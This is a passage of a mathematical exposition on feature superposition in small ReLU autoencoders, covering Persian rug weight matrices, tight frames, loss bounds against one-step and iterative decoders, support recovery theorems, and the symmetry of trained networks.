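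The carpet pattern has the same origin. If i and j are both in the second half of the numbering, their leading ones cancel in i ⊕ j. The lower right quarter of R is therefore a copy of the upper left, and the other two quarters are copies of each other. Each quarter splits in the same way, down to single entries. For n = 8, the upper left quarter is a 4 × 4 identity matrix, and the upper right has 1/2 on its diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else.

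Cowsik and colleagues show a matrix with n = 256, m = 40 and S chosen at random. The first row determines the rest, so the matrix's 65,536 entries take at most 256 different values. The squares of the 255 off-diagonal entries in a row add up to 256/40 − 1 = 5.4, so the root-mean-square overlap is √(5.4/255), or about 0.146. Every overlap is an average of 40 signs, so it is a multiple of 0.05. When a and b are optimised numerically, such matrices have essentially the same loss as trained networks.

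### When minimal variance is not enough

The bound holds for every choice of S, but the loss can vary greatly with S. For n = 8 and m = 4, three sets of columns give the following overlaps.

| i ⊕ j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| S = {1, 2, 4, 7} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| S = {0, 3, 5, 6} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

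In all three cases the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to 1. With S = {1, 2, 4, 7}, the features form pairs that point in opposite directions, and each pair has its own dimension. With S = {0, 3, 5, 6}, the two features in a pair point in the same direction, so the hidden layer stores only their sum and no decoder can determine which one is active.

The set {0, 3, 5, 6} is a subgroup because it contains the exclusive-or of any two of its members. In general, if S is a subgroup with m elements, every entry of R is 0 or 1, and the features fall into m mutually orthogonal blocks of 1/ρ features each. All features in a block share one direction. Borobia and colleagues describe this arrangement as several copies of one orthonormal basis placed side by side, and note that it reaches the bound exactly even though its features cannot be identified.

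The loss of this arrangement has an exact formula. Let s be the sum of the features in a block. They are statistically alike, so given s they all have the same expected value, and these values must add up to s. The best estimate of each feature is therefore ρs. Its mean squared error is

(1 − ρ)(p/3 − p²/4),

which is the loss of the best linear network. For small p it is close to (1 − ρ)p/3, so it falls only in proportion to p, and the ReLU gains nothing.

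With n = 8,192, m = 1,024 and p = 0.01, a subgroup gives a loss of 0.0029 per feature. The Gaussian formula with the same σ, about 0.15, gives only 0.0008. The formula fails because each output receives interference from just seven other features, however large n is. With probability 0.99⁷, or 93%, none of the seven is active and the interference is zero. When one of them is active, its full value reaches the output and looks exactly like the output's own feature. The statistic Λ is 1/√7, or 0.38, and does not shrink as the network grows.

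A random choice of S avoids this in a large network. For i ≠ j, the terms of R_ij are m signs drawn without replacement from a row of H with equally many +1s and −1s. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average exceeds t in absolute value is at most 2exp(−mt²/2). The first row of R determines all the others, so only n − 1 such averages matter, and with high probability the largest is at most of order √((log n)/m). This goes to zero as n and m grow at fixed ρ, and so does Λ, which is at most the largest overlap divided by √(1/ρ − 1). Cowsik and colleagues checked numerically that their matrix has the required statistics. This calculation shows why it should have them, and why its interference becomes Gaussian in the large-system limit.

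Even at n = 256 and m = 40, a random S almost never merges two features completely. That would require one of the 255 rows of H that are half plus signs to have a plus sign in all 40 chosen columns. The chance is below 2⁻⁴⁰ for each row, so the total chance is less than one in four billion.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* derives a similar pair of conditions for a different problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask when the ReLU output is nonzero for exactly the active features, each of which has value 1. Their guarantee for random inputs requires a nearly tight frame, which limits the variance of the interference, and a small largest overlap, which limits how much interference any single feature contributes. Merged features have a largest overlap of 1, so the guarantee does not cover them.

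Concentrated interference can give a lower loss than spread-out interference. Opposed pairs fail only when both members are active, so their loss is p²/6 per feature, or 0.000017 at p = 0.01. Spread-out overlaps with the same ρ = 1/2 and the same σ give about 0.0001 by the Gaussian formula, roughly six times as much. Both arrangements are symmetric across features. A tight frame with spread-out overlaps thus gives the lowest loss among symmetric networks with Gaussian interference, but not among all networks. At smaller ρ, there are too few dimensions for each opposed pair to have its own.

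### How much freedom remains

Rugs with different S are only a few of the matrices that reach the bound. A projection of rank m corresponds to an m-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and such subspaces have m(n − m) degrees of freedom. The diagonal entries of the projection always add up to m, so making all of them equal imposes n − 1 further conditions. This leaves

m(n − m) − (n − 1) = (m − 1)(n − m − 1)

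dimensions of matrices W with the same minimal variance. At n = 256 and m = 40 there are 8,385 of them. At n = 8,192 and m = 819 there are about six million.

Dykema and Strawn prove in *Manifold structure of spaces of spherical tight frames* that this count is exact when n and m have no common factor, and that the solutions then form a smooth surface. If n and m have a common factor, some tight frames split into smaller tight frames in orthogonal subspaces. The count still holds for frames that do not split, and the frames that split form pieces of lower dimension.

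The simplest example with any freedom is four features in two dimensions, where the formula leaves one free dimension. Four unit vectors in a plane form a tight frame when, after doubling their angles, they add up to zero. Four unit vectors in a plane that add up to zero must form two opposite pairs, and halving the angles turns each opposite pair into two perpendicular vectors. A solution is therefore two perpendicular pairs, with any angle between one pair and the other. Dykema and Strawn find that, up to rotations and reflections of the plane, these solutions form a graph with 12 vertices and 24 edges. At the vertices, the four features lie on only two lines, and features on the same line are either identical or opposite.

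Merged features are an extreme case of splitting, because each block has only one dimension. For given blocks, the only choice is the sign of each feature's direction, so these solutions form a piece of dimension zero. Splitting is harmless when the blocks are large. For example, a network could divide its features and hidden dimensions into two halves that don't interfere with each other, and each output would still receive interference from many features.

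When n = m + 1, as in the triangle, the only freedom the formula leaves is to reverse some of the directions. This changes neither the squared overlaps nor the variance, but it does affect a small network. Reversing one vector of the triangle makes two of its three overlaps positive, and the ReLU can then no longer remove that interference without a bias. In a large network with many small overlaps of both signs, the interference is close to Gaussian before and after the reversal, so the loss barely changes.

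Training can therefore end at very different matrices with almost the same loss. In an untied network, inserting any invertible m × m matrix and its inverse between encoder and decoder also changes the individual weights without changing W. This gives the weights m² more dimensions of freedom than W, or 1,600 at m = 40.

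## How the loss falls with width when features are rare

With the interference variance σ² at its minimum, the loss of a symmetric network depends only on p and ρ. When features are rare and the layer is very narrow, the loss per feature is close to p/3, the same as for a network that always returns zero. Once ρ is well above p ln(1/p), the loss is about (p²/6ρ) ln(1/p), so doubling the width halves the loss.

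### Very narrow layers

The minimal variance is σ² = (p/3 − p²/4)(1/ρ − 1). If p stays fixed while ρ goes to zero, σ grows without limit, and the sum x_i + ν_i at output i carries almost no information about x_i. Cowsik and colleagues substitute the best gain into the loss for this case and obtain p/3 plus a term of order p². The network does best by setting the gain to zero and returning the mean p/2 for every input, so the remaining loss is the variance of the feature, p/3 − p²/4.

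The best linear network has the same loss as the ReLU network at ρ = 0, and increasing the width to ρ = 0.05 removes only 5% of it. The ReLU network can remove over 90% at that width if the features are rare enough.

### Where the bias has to sit

When p is much smaller than ρ and ρ is much smaller than 1, σ² is about p/(3ρ), which is small. Even small interference can add significantly to the loss, because absent features far outnumber active ones.

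Let the gain be close to 1 and the bias be −tσ. Cowsik and colleagues bound the loss from an absent feature by (σ²/2)e^(−t²/2). An active feature has an error of at least about σ² from the interference itself, and this enters the total with weight p. The leakage from absent features falls to the same level when e^(−t²/2) is about p, so

b ≈ −σ√(2 ln(1/p)).

At half this threshold, e^(−t²/2) would be p^(1/4), and leakage would dominate the loss. A much higher threshold would remove little additional leakage but distort the active features more.

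The distortion is now the largest part of the loss. The bias subtracts tσ from every active feature, and it silences those with values below about tσ. If tσ is small, the silenced features are a fraction tσ of the active ones and lose at most about (tσ)² each, so their share is of order (tσ)³ and can be neglected. With the gain fixed at 1, the others have a squared error of t²σ². Multiplying by p gives

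L ≈ p · 2 ln(1/p) · p/(3ρ) = (2/3)(p²/ρ) ln(1/p).

One factor of p is the probability that the feature is active. The other comes from σ², which is proportional to the number of other active features. A linear network has only the first factor, because it cannot suppress the interference on absent features.

Cowsik and colleagues derive an upper bound of this order under the condition p ≪ ρ. This condition is slightly too weak, because tσ must also be small, which requires ρ to be large compared with p ln(1/p). If ρ = 10p and p goes to zero, σ stays at about 0.18 while t grows without limit, so the threshold eventually exceeds 1, the largest value a feature can have. The ReLU then sets active features to zero along with absent ones, and the loss returns to p/3. Their example, ρ = p^(1−ε) with ε between 0 and 1, meets the stronger condition.

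### The gain and the constant

A gain above 1 makes up for part of what the bias takes away. In the earlier approximation for L_on, the distortion is E[((a − 1)u − |b|)²]. Minimising it is a least-squares problem in which a multiple of u has to approximate the constant |b|. The solution is

a − 1 ≈ |b| E[u]/E[u²],

and the error that remains is b² Var(u)/E[u²]. The interference term a²σ² also depends on a, but it changes the best gain only at the next order in σ.

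For values uniform on [0, 1], E[u] = 1/2 and E[u²] = 1/3. The gain is then 1 + 1.5|b|, and the remaining distortion is b²/4, a quarter of its value at gain 1. With b = −0.1 and no interference, the gain is 1.15, so the model outputs 1.05 for a value of 1 and 0.13 for a value of 0.2. Only a value of 2/3 is unchanged.

Reducing the earlier result by a factor of four gives

L ≈ (1/6)(p²/ρ) ln(1/p).

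For other distributions of values, σ² is about pE[u²]/ρ. E[u²] cancels, leaving L ≈ 2 Var(u)(p²/ρ) ln(1/p). Guo and colleagues derive this formula by expanding the gain and bias in powers of the interference. Their active values are uniform on [0, 2], with variance 1/3, so their constant is 2/3. Rescaling the values to [0, 1] divides squared errors by four and gives 1/6 again.

The logarithmic term therefore arises because active values vary. If every active feature had the same value, the right gain would restore that value exactly and the term would vanish, but interference would still cause a loss of order p²/ρ.

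We can check the gain against a trained network that Cowsik and colleagues report, with 512 features and p = 0.045. Its biases are −0.18 ± 0.01, so the first-order formula predicts a gain of 1.27. The diagonal entries of its effective matrix are 1.29 ± 0.01.

The match is closer than the approximation's accuracy justifies. A full numerical solution of the scalar problem, at the σ for which a bias of −0.18 is optimal, gives a gain of about 1.21. The measured bias may also need a correction, because b in the formula includes the mean interference. If one feature's overlaps sum to −1, as in the networks of Guo and colleagues, the effective bias is −0.21. The first-order formula then gives a gain of 1.31, and the full solution gives 1.24. With only 23 active features on average, the interference in this network may also not be Gaussian enough for the full solution to be exact. The check therefore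 supports the mechanism, in which a negative bias goes with a gain well above 1, but it can't confirm the gain to two decimal places.

### A numerical comparison with the linear network

Take p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, so that 20 features share each hidden dimension. The best linear network has a loss of 0.95 × 0.000333, or 316 millionths per feature. The leading-order formula for the ReLU network gives

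(1/6) × (10⁻⁶/0.05) × 6.91 = 23 millionths,

which is about 14 times less. The table compares this formula with the full scalar loss, minimised numerically over the gain and bias. All losses are in millionths per feature, and a network that always returns zero has a loss of 333.

| ρ | σ | Best linear network | ReLU, leading order | ReLU, full scalar loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.257 | 331 | 230 | 269 |
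| 0.01 | 0.182 | 330 | 115 | 157 |
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 316 | 23 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 0.037 | 266 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

At ρ = 0.05, the ReLU network's loss is lower than the linear network's by a factor of 12 in the full calculation and 14 in the leading-order formula. The formula comes this close partly because its errors offset each other. It sets the threshold at 3.7 standard deviations, while the best value is 2.9, so it overstates the distortion. But it also omits two other sources of loss, interference on active features and leakage from absent ones.

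The threshold approaches its limiting form slowly. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives t²/2 ≈ ln(1/p) − 3 ln t + 0.5, and the 3 ln t term is not small at any realistic p. The gain formula also converges slowly. In this example, the best gain is 1.40 with a bias of −0.33, while the first-order formula gives 1.49 for that bias.

In the narrowest case, the ReLU network improves on the linear one by less than a fifth, even though ρ is five times p. A network this narrow can do better by leaving out some features.

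### A floor for every one-step decoder

The ReLU is only one of the functions that could turn x_i + ν_i into an estimate of x_i. Cowsik and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds for all of them. They drop the loss from absent features entirely, which amounts to assuming that the decoder makes no mistakes on them. What remains is

L ≥ p E[(u − f(u + ν))²]

for an arbitrary function f. The best f returns the conditional mean of u given y = u + ν, and its error is the conditional variance of u given y, averaged over y.

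The active value u is uniform, so its distribution given y is a Gaussian centred on y with standard deviation σ, cut off at 0 and 1. If y is at least σ from both ends, u lies within σ of y with probability at least 0.68. Within that range its variance is 0.29σ², so the conditional variance of u is at least about 0.2σ². For σ up to 1/4, y is this far from both ends with probability at least 0.46. The loss is therefore at least about 0.09pσ², which is of order p²/ρ.

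The proof only needs some positive constant, and this one is far from sharp. When σ is small, the cut-offs matter only near the ends of the interval, and the average conditional variance approaches σ². The floor then approaches pσ², or p²/(3ρ).

Even a decoder that selects the active features perfectly cannot get below this floor. Some decoders keep only the largest few outputs, or use a separate gate to control which outputs pass. These methods can reduce errors about which features are active, but the value of each selected feature still contains interference.

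The floor does not apply to features that are always 0 or 1. The guarantee of Ivanitskiy and colleagues implies that a single ReLU step finds exactly which of these features are active, with high probability, when np is far below m/log n and the frame meets the conditions given earlier. A decoder that knows active features always equal 1 could then return their values without error.

The floor also assumes Gaussian interference. At ρ = 1/2 it is p²/3, which is twice the loss of opposed pairs.

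### Is the ReLU within a constant factor of the best?

The abstract of *The Persian Rug* states that any elementwise or filtering operation can improve the loss by at most a constant factor. The paper proves this only up to a factor of order ln(1/p), because its upper bound for the ReLU is of order (p²/ρ) ln(1/p) and its lower bound for all one-step decoders is of order p²/ρ. In the body of the paper, Cowsik and colleagues say that the two bounds agree "up to logarithmic factors".

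A simple alternative to the ReLU, the hard threshold, shows that the gap between the two bounds is real and not the result of a weak proof. A hard-threshold decoder returns x_i + ν_i unchanged when it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Unlike the ReLU, it subtracts nothing from the features that pass.

If the threshold tσ is slightly above σ√(2 ln(1/p)), leakage from absent features is negligible compared with pσ². The decoder still loses active features with values below the threshold, which adds about p(tσ)³/3 to the loss, but this is also negligible when t³σ is small. The remaining loss is pσ², from interference on the features that pass. For wide enough layers with rare enough features, the loss with a hard threshold therefore reaches the floor of p²/(3ρ).

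The ReLU's loss is larger than this by a factor of

½ ln(1/p),

which is 3.5 at p = 0.001 and 6.9 at p = 10⁻⁶. It has no upper limit as p goes to zero, so the claim about a constant factor is false in the limit that the paper studies. The correct statement is that better one-step functions can gain at most a factor of order ln(1/p).

In practice the difference is often small. At p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, the best hard threshold has a loss of about 20 millionths, compared with 26 for the ReLU. The threshold has to be 0.33, so the decoder misses about a third of the active features, and these account for most of its loss. At ρ = 0.5 the interference is weaker, and the hard threshold has slightly less than half the ReLU's loss. Neither function changes the factor p²/ρ, which is essentially what Cowsik and colleagues conclude.

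### Why iterative decoding can do better

The floor comes from the rule that output i may use only x_i + ν_i. The iterative algorithm of Donoho and colleagues uses all m hidden numbers in every round, so it can recover a sparse enough input exactly if the encoding matrix is suitable. At the start its estimate is zero, so the mean squared error is p/3 and the interference has variance p/(3ρ). After each round, the interference that remains has a variance of

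τ² = (mean squared error of the current estimate)/ρ.

In the example with p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.05, a first estimate with an error of 26 millionths would reduce the standard deviation of the interference from 0.080 to 0.023.

Whether the error goes all the way to zero depends on what happens when it is already small. Nearly every active feature then exceeds the threshold tτ, and with gain 1 its squared error is (1 + t²)τ², from the interference and the bias. An absent feature has an error of τ²G(t), where G(t) = (1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t) is the bracket in the earlier formula for L_off. A round multiplies the mean squared error by

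[p(1 + t²) + (1 − p)G(t)]/ρ,

and the iteration converges to the exact input if some t makes this less than 1. Donoho and colleagues show that the error never shrinks more slowly than this, even in the early rounds. The condition does not depend on how large the active values are.

At p = 0.001, the numerator has a minimum of 0.0084 at t ≈ 2.4. Exact recovery is therefore possible when ρ exceeds 0.0084, or about 8.4 hidden dimensions per active feature. At ρ = 0.05, each round leaves at most 17% of the error, so ten rounds leave less than a ten-millionth of it. At ρ = 0.01, each round leaves up to 84%, but the error still goes to zero. The best ReLU autoencoder of that width leaves almost half of the original error.

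When ρ is small, the requirement approaches 2 ln(1/ρ) dimensions per active feature. The iterative decoder therefore needs a width of order np times a logarithm, and the ReLU needs a width of the same order before its loss falls well below p/3. Above that width, the ReLU's loss falls as 1/ρ, while the iterative decoder's error is zero.

These calculations rely on the correction term that keeps the interference Gaussian from round to round. *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010) proves that, with this term, they are accurate for Gaussian random matrices in the large-system limit. In simulations, Donoho and colleagues found similar limits for matrices made of randomly chosen rows of a Fourier transform. The Persian rug is built from randomly chosen columns of a Hadamard matrix, which is closely related to the Fourier transform, so the same limits plausibly apply to it, but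 they cannot apply to tight frames with merged features.

This picture is consistent with worst-case results about linear decoding, because the autoencoder's loss is an average over random inputs, on which the interference terms largely cancel. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a fixed linear decoder needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to keep every output accurate on every sparse input, whereas compressed sensing needs a width only linear in that number, up to logarithms. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for random directions and a fixed set of active features, a width proportional to the size of that set times log n is enough to keep all errors below a fixed tolerance with high probability. The decoded values still contain errors, which linear decoding does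 not remove.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for features in language models, usually have a one-step encoder of the same form. Vompa likens the ReLU version to a learned iterative thresholding network without the iterations. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder cannot match the recovery that compressed sensing achieves.

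## What has been proved about this model and close variants

The lower bound on the interference variance and the floor for one-step decoders with Gaussian interference are both proved. The equal rows of W have only been observed in training. Two papers from 2026 prove results that don't assume equal rows, but each changes the model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace the ReLU with an odd power and keep the squared error. Ivanitskiy and colleagues keep the ReLU but require the model only to identify which features are active.

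### A power in place of the ReLU

In the first variant, output i is the k-th power of (Wx)_i, where k is a fixed odd number such as 3. The weights are tied, there is no bias, and active values are symmetric about zero. Raising to the k-th power suppresses small interference, much as a threshold does. For example, cubing turns 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves 1 unchanged.

Let R be the largest amount by which such a network can lower the total error of an all-zero output. Without overlapping directions, at most m features have a direction, and R is of order pm. With overlap allowed, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove that for large enough m and n > m^k,

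C₁ min(pm^k, mp^(1/k)) ≤ R ≤ C₂ pm^k,

where the constants depend only on k and the distribution of active values. If p is at most m^(−k), the two sides agree up to a constant. The network then does about as well as if m^k features, and not just m, had a dimension each.

The upper bound comes from multiplying out the power. With m = 2 and k = 3, an output is

(f₁h₁ + f₂h₂)³ = f₁³h₁³ + 3f₁²f₂h₁²h₂ + 3f₁f₂²h₁h₂² + f₂³h₂³,

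where h is the hidden vector and f the feature's direction. This is a linear function of the four products h₁³, h₁²h₂, h₁h₂² and h₂³. In general, the products of k hidden numbers form the tensor power of h, which has m^k entries, so the network is a linear readout from a layer of width m^k. Allowing arbitrary readout weights can only increase R. Once the entries are replaced by uncorrelated combinations, each combination can lower the total error by at most the variance of one feature, which gives the bound. Many products coincide, so the true count is smaller (220 instead of 1,000 for m = 10 and k = 3), but it is of the same order.

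For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct m^k unit vectors in m dimensions whose overlaps are all at most C/√m. By Welch's bound, the largest overlap can't be much smaller than 1/√m. When one feature is active, the squared leakage into another output is at most C^(2k)/m^k, so the total over m^k outputs is at most a constant.

If m is a power of two, the construction labels the hidden coordinates by the elements x of a finite field. Each feature is a polynomial a₀x + a₁x³ + … + a_(k−1)x^(2k−1), whose value at x determines the sign of coordinate x. By a theorem of Weil, two features overlap by at most (2k − 2)/√m. Features that differ only in a₀ are orthogonal, so the vectors split into m^(k−1) orthonormal bases. Together, the vectors form an equal-norm tight frame with the same minimal variance as the symmetric solution.

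Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds such structured weights, but their lower bound doesn't depend on that structure. The largest overlap between random directions is of order √(log m/m), slightly too big for the construction, but the proof only uses sums of powers of the overlaps. For k = 3, the average sixth power of a random overlap is below 15/m³, so the leakage again adds up to a constant.

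When p exceeds m^(−k), the proof assigns directions to only about mp^(1/k − 1) features and leaves out the rest. With m = 15, k = 3 and p = 0.01, that is about 320 out of a possible 3,375. In this range, a second upper bound limits R to at most order m. It holds for any activation function, because its proof gives the decoder the list of active features, so the m hidden numbers only have to supply those features' values. The bound requires the active values to have a strongly log-concave density, such as a Gaussian, so it doesn't cover the uniform distribution.

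The bounds don't meet between the extremes. For k = 3, the gap is widest at p = 1/m², where the bounds differ by a factor of m^(2/3), up to constants. Simulations with n = 6,000, k = 3 and widths of 10 and 15 showed the predicted proportionality to p for very rare features, but were inconclusive at larger p.

These results confirm that overlap lowers the squared error even when nothing forces the rows of W to be alike. They don't test the constants in the symmetric solution, and the condition n > m^k excludes the large-system limit, in which n is only a fixed multiple of m. Still, a comparison with the general upper bound suggests some agreement. The ReLU formula predicts that a layer removes most of the error once m is well above np ln(1/p), and the amount removed is then of order m/ln(1/p), within a logarithmic factor of the bound.

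### Finding the active features in random inputs

For their tied network with binary features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues count an output as correct if it is nonzero exactly when its feature is active, a criterion called support recovery. This criterion would not work with continuous values, because some active features would be too small to pass any useful threshold.

Their Theorem 1 concerns random inputs. Let f_i be the direction of feature i, α the smallest squared length, κ the largest absolute overlap of two different directions, and λ the largest eigenvalue of W. Features are active independently with probability p, and the network is

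x̂ = 2 ReLU(Wx + b), with b_i = −½‖f_i‖² − p Σ_{j≠i} ⟨f_i, f_j⟩.

For any ε > 0, all n outputs are correct with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

p ≤ (1/λ)[α/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − κ/6].

If the directions also have length one, then for any δ between 0 and 1 the condition

p ≤ (1/λ)[δ²/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − δκ/6]

guarantees, with the same probability, that the outputs are correct and that each lies within δ of its input.

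The bias puts the threshold halfway between absent and active. Before the ReLU, output i equals

‖f_i‖²(x_i − ½) + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨f_i, f_j⟩(x_j − p),

so it has the right sign whenever the second term is smaller than ½‖f_i‖² in absolute value. Bernstein's inequality bounds the probability of a larger deviation, using the variance of the sum and the size of its largest term. Adding this probability over n outputs produces the logarithm. The symmetric solution relies on the central limit theorem at this point, whereas Bernstein's inequality is valid for a network of any size.

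For a tight frame of unit vectors, λ = 1/ρ and the first condition becomes

np ≤ m[1/(8 ln(2n/ε)) − κ/6].

If κ is much smaller than 1/ln n, the network can handle about m/ln n active features. If the directions also sum to zero, every output has the same bias, p − ½. The theorem shows that equal lengths, a tight frame and a common negative bias are sufficient for recovery, but not that the best network has them.

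The term κ/6 makes the guarantee weak at realistic sizes. With n = 8,192, m = 1,024 and ε = 0.01, κ must be below 0.052. A Persian rug of this size with randomly chosen columns has a largest overlap of about 0.12, so the theorem guarantees nothing for it. Even with the smallest overlap that Welch's bound allows, 0.029, the guarantee would cover only four active features on average.

The factor 8, on the other hand, is the right one for a threshold halfway between absent and active. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, find the exact leading-order width for random Gaussian directions and s randomly chosen active features. With a halfway threshold it is 8s ln(n − s). With the best common threshold it is

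s(√(2 ln s) + √(2 ln(n − s)))²,

which is close to 2s ln n when ln s is much smaller than ln n. Absent features are so much more numerous that their largest interference exceeds that of the active ones, and moving the threshold up makes room for it.

Support recovery is in one respect stricter than squared error. If p and ρ stay fixed while n grows, the condition in Theorem 1 eventually fails, because even a tiny error rate per output produces a mistake somewhere when there are enough outputs. For binary features with p = 0.001, ρ = 0.05, n = 10,000 and a halfway threshold, the Gaussian formula gives each absent feature a 0.00014 probability of producing an output, or about 1.4 false positives per input. The recovered set is then usually wrong, although the false positives add very little to the average squared error. Theorem 1 therefore does not cover the large-system limit of Cowsik and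 colleagues.

### Every input instead of most inputs

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also find an exact criterion for the largest s such that some bias recovers every input with at most s active features. For each feature i, the absolute values of its s largest positive overlaps and its s − 1 most negative overlaps with other features must sum to less than ‖f_i‖².

The first group gives the highest activation that feature i can reach while absent, and the second gives the lowest it can reach while active. If the second is higher, there is a bias that separates the two cases. Checking this only requires sorting each row of W, whereas the corresponding condition in compressed sensing is hard to verify.

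In an equiangular tight frame, all overlaps have the same absolute value. For real frames of this kind with n > m + 1, the largest s is

⌊½⌈√(m(n − 1)/(n − m))⌉⌋,

or about ½√m when n is much larger than m. For 50 features in 25 dimensions the overlaps are ±1/7 and the formula gives s = 3. Four active features can raise an absent one to 4/7, and three active features can lower a fourth to 1 − 3/7, which is also 4/7, so no threshold separates the two cases. This is the size of frame in the earlier example, where the network correctly recovered an input with six active features. Many inputs beyond the worst-case limit cause no trouble.

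The difference comes from cancellation. With overlaps of size 1/√m and random signs, s active features produce interference of about √(s/m), which stays small until s is close to m, up to logarithmic factors. But an adversary can choose s features whose overlaps with one output all have the same sign, so the interference is s/√m, which is large once s reaches √m.

For Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the worst-case limit on s is between order √(m/ln n) and order √m. Their explicit bounds are loose. At n = 8,192 and m = 1,024, with probability at least 90%, the largest s is between 1 and 108.

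*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* extends its worst-case lower bound on width to binary features and decoders with a bias and an activation function. Whatever the weights, the required width is still at least of order s² ln(n/s)/ln s, even with separate encoding and decoding directions. The proof starts from Alon's theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have a sizeable entry elsewhere. Every large enough group of features therefore contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem on graphs then implies that some output has at least 2s interfering features. At least s of these interfere with the same sign, and activating them makes the output fail.

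### Is the symmetric solution optimal?

Nobody appears to have proved that a statistically symmetric W with Gaussian interference minimises the squared error of the ReLU network. An explicit construction shows that the claim is false for the untied network of Cowsik and colleagues when features are rare enough.

Divide the features into blocks of B and give each block three hidden dimensions of its own. Place the features of a block at equally spaced angles θ_j on a circle. Encode feature j as (cos θ_j, sin θ_j, 1) and decode feature i with (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, −c)/(1 − c), where c = cos(2π/B). Within a block,

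W_ij = (cos(θ_i − θ_j) − c)/(1 − c).

The diagonal entries are 1 and all others are zero or negative. With no bias, an absent feature never produces an output, and a feature that is active alone in its block comes back exactly, whatever its value. Errors arise only when two features in a block are active together, and an active feature then loses at most its whole value. The loss per feature is therefore at most

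(p/3)[1 − (1 − p)^(B−1)], with B = 3/ρ,

which is less than p²/ρ. The symmetric solution has a loss of about (p²/6ρ) ln(1/p), so for small enough p it is worse, by a factor that grows without limit. The table compares the two at p = 0.001, in millionths per feature.

| ρ | Features per block | Symmetric solution | Block network, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 | 269 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 157 | 86 |
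| 0.05 | 60 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

All rows of this W have the same gain, bias and variance, but the Gaussian condition fails because each output receives input only from its own block. At ρ = 0.05 the interference variance is over 100,000 times the minimum, because opposite features in a block have a weight of −364 between them, but the interference is almost always zero when it matters. Gradient descent may have trouble reaching such extreme weights, and the networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained had the small, evenly spread weights of the symmetric solution. A tied network can't implement this construction, because W has a negative eigenvalue. At ρ = ½, though, the opposed pairs described earlier outperform the symmetric solution in tied networks too.

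A proof is much closer for networks with Gaussian interference. Let P be the projection onto the row space of W. If row i of a matrix lies in that space and has diagonal entry 1, its squared entries sum to at least 1/P_ii. The P_ii sum to at most m, so we can treat h = P_ii as feature i's share of the width. The feature's interference variance is then at least (p/3 − p²/4)(1/h − 1).

Let g(h) be the best scalar loss at that variance. If the loss increases with σ, equal shares are optimal whenever the tangent to g at h = ρ lies on or below g for all h between 0 and 1. For wide enough layers, g is roughly proportional to 1/h, which is convex. Near h = 0, g levels off at the loss of a constant output, so the tangent condition fails in very narrow layers.

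Four steps therefore remain without proof:

1. The ReLU loss, at the best gain and bias, increases with σ.
2. The tangent condition holds above some definite width, so that equal rows are optimal among networks with Gaussian interference.
3. In tied networks with ρ below ½ and rare features, no arrangement with non-Gaussian interference does better.
4. Gradient descent reaches the symmetric solution from ordinary starting weights. The evidence for this comes from experiments.

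## Large trained networks with equal features

In the largest networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained, all features have nearly the same gain, bias and interference variance, and their loss is essentially the same as that of the artificial Persian rug matrix. This is the main evidence that gradient descent reaches the symmetric solution. It doesn't show that this solution is the best, and at some widths a simple arrangement of opposed pairs would have a much lower loss.

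### The training runs

Cowsik and colleagues trained the autoencoder with separate encoding and decoding matrices, for many combinations of p and ρ, with n from 128 to 8,192. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. They drew 1,024 new random inputs for every step, so the network could not memorise them and the training loss was an unbiased estimate of the expected loss.

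Each run stopped once the average loss over the last 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100. Chance variation between batches can end a run too early under this rule, especially in small networks. At p = 0.01, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5% of the loss for n = 128 and below 0.1% for n = 8,192. Some of the unevenness in the small networks may therefore come from unfinished training.

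### Four measures of symmetry

For each trained network, Cowsik and colleagues computed four quantities from the effective matrix W and the biases. They plotted each quantity as a heat map over p and ρ, with a separate map for each of three values of n.

| Quantity | n = 128 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the diagonal entries of W | high where p and ρ are both small | low |
| Variance of the biases | relatively high, but low near p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5 | generally lower |
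| Differences between rows in interference variance | noticeable | almost none |
| Λ, for the row with the most concentrated weights | low only where p is large | low |

Cowsik and colleagues suggest that the diagonal entries vary in small networks because each row has few off-diagonal entries, so the total interference differs by chance from row to row. An output with a larger gain also needs a larger bias, so the biases follow the diagonal entries and the maps of the two quantities look alike.

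A network with only hundreds of features can be fairly symmetric. In the earlier example with n = 512 and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries vary by only about 1% and the biases by about 6%. The off-diagonal entries look like noise with a mean near zero.

Part of the trend with n would occur without any training. Suppose the encoding directions are random and the decoder is the best linear one, scaled so that every gain is 1. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the interference variance across rows is then about 40% of the mean at n = 128 but only 5% at n = 8,192. If the off-diagonal entries are Gaussian, a typical row's Λ_i falls from 0.14 to 0.018 over the same range. Random matrices therefore become more symmetric in both respects as they grow. The maps show that large networks remain unstructured after training, even though training can give small networks a very regular structure.

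### Trained weights compared with the Persian rug

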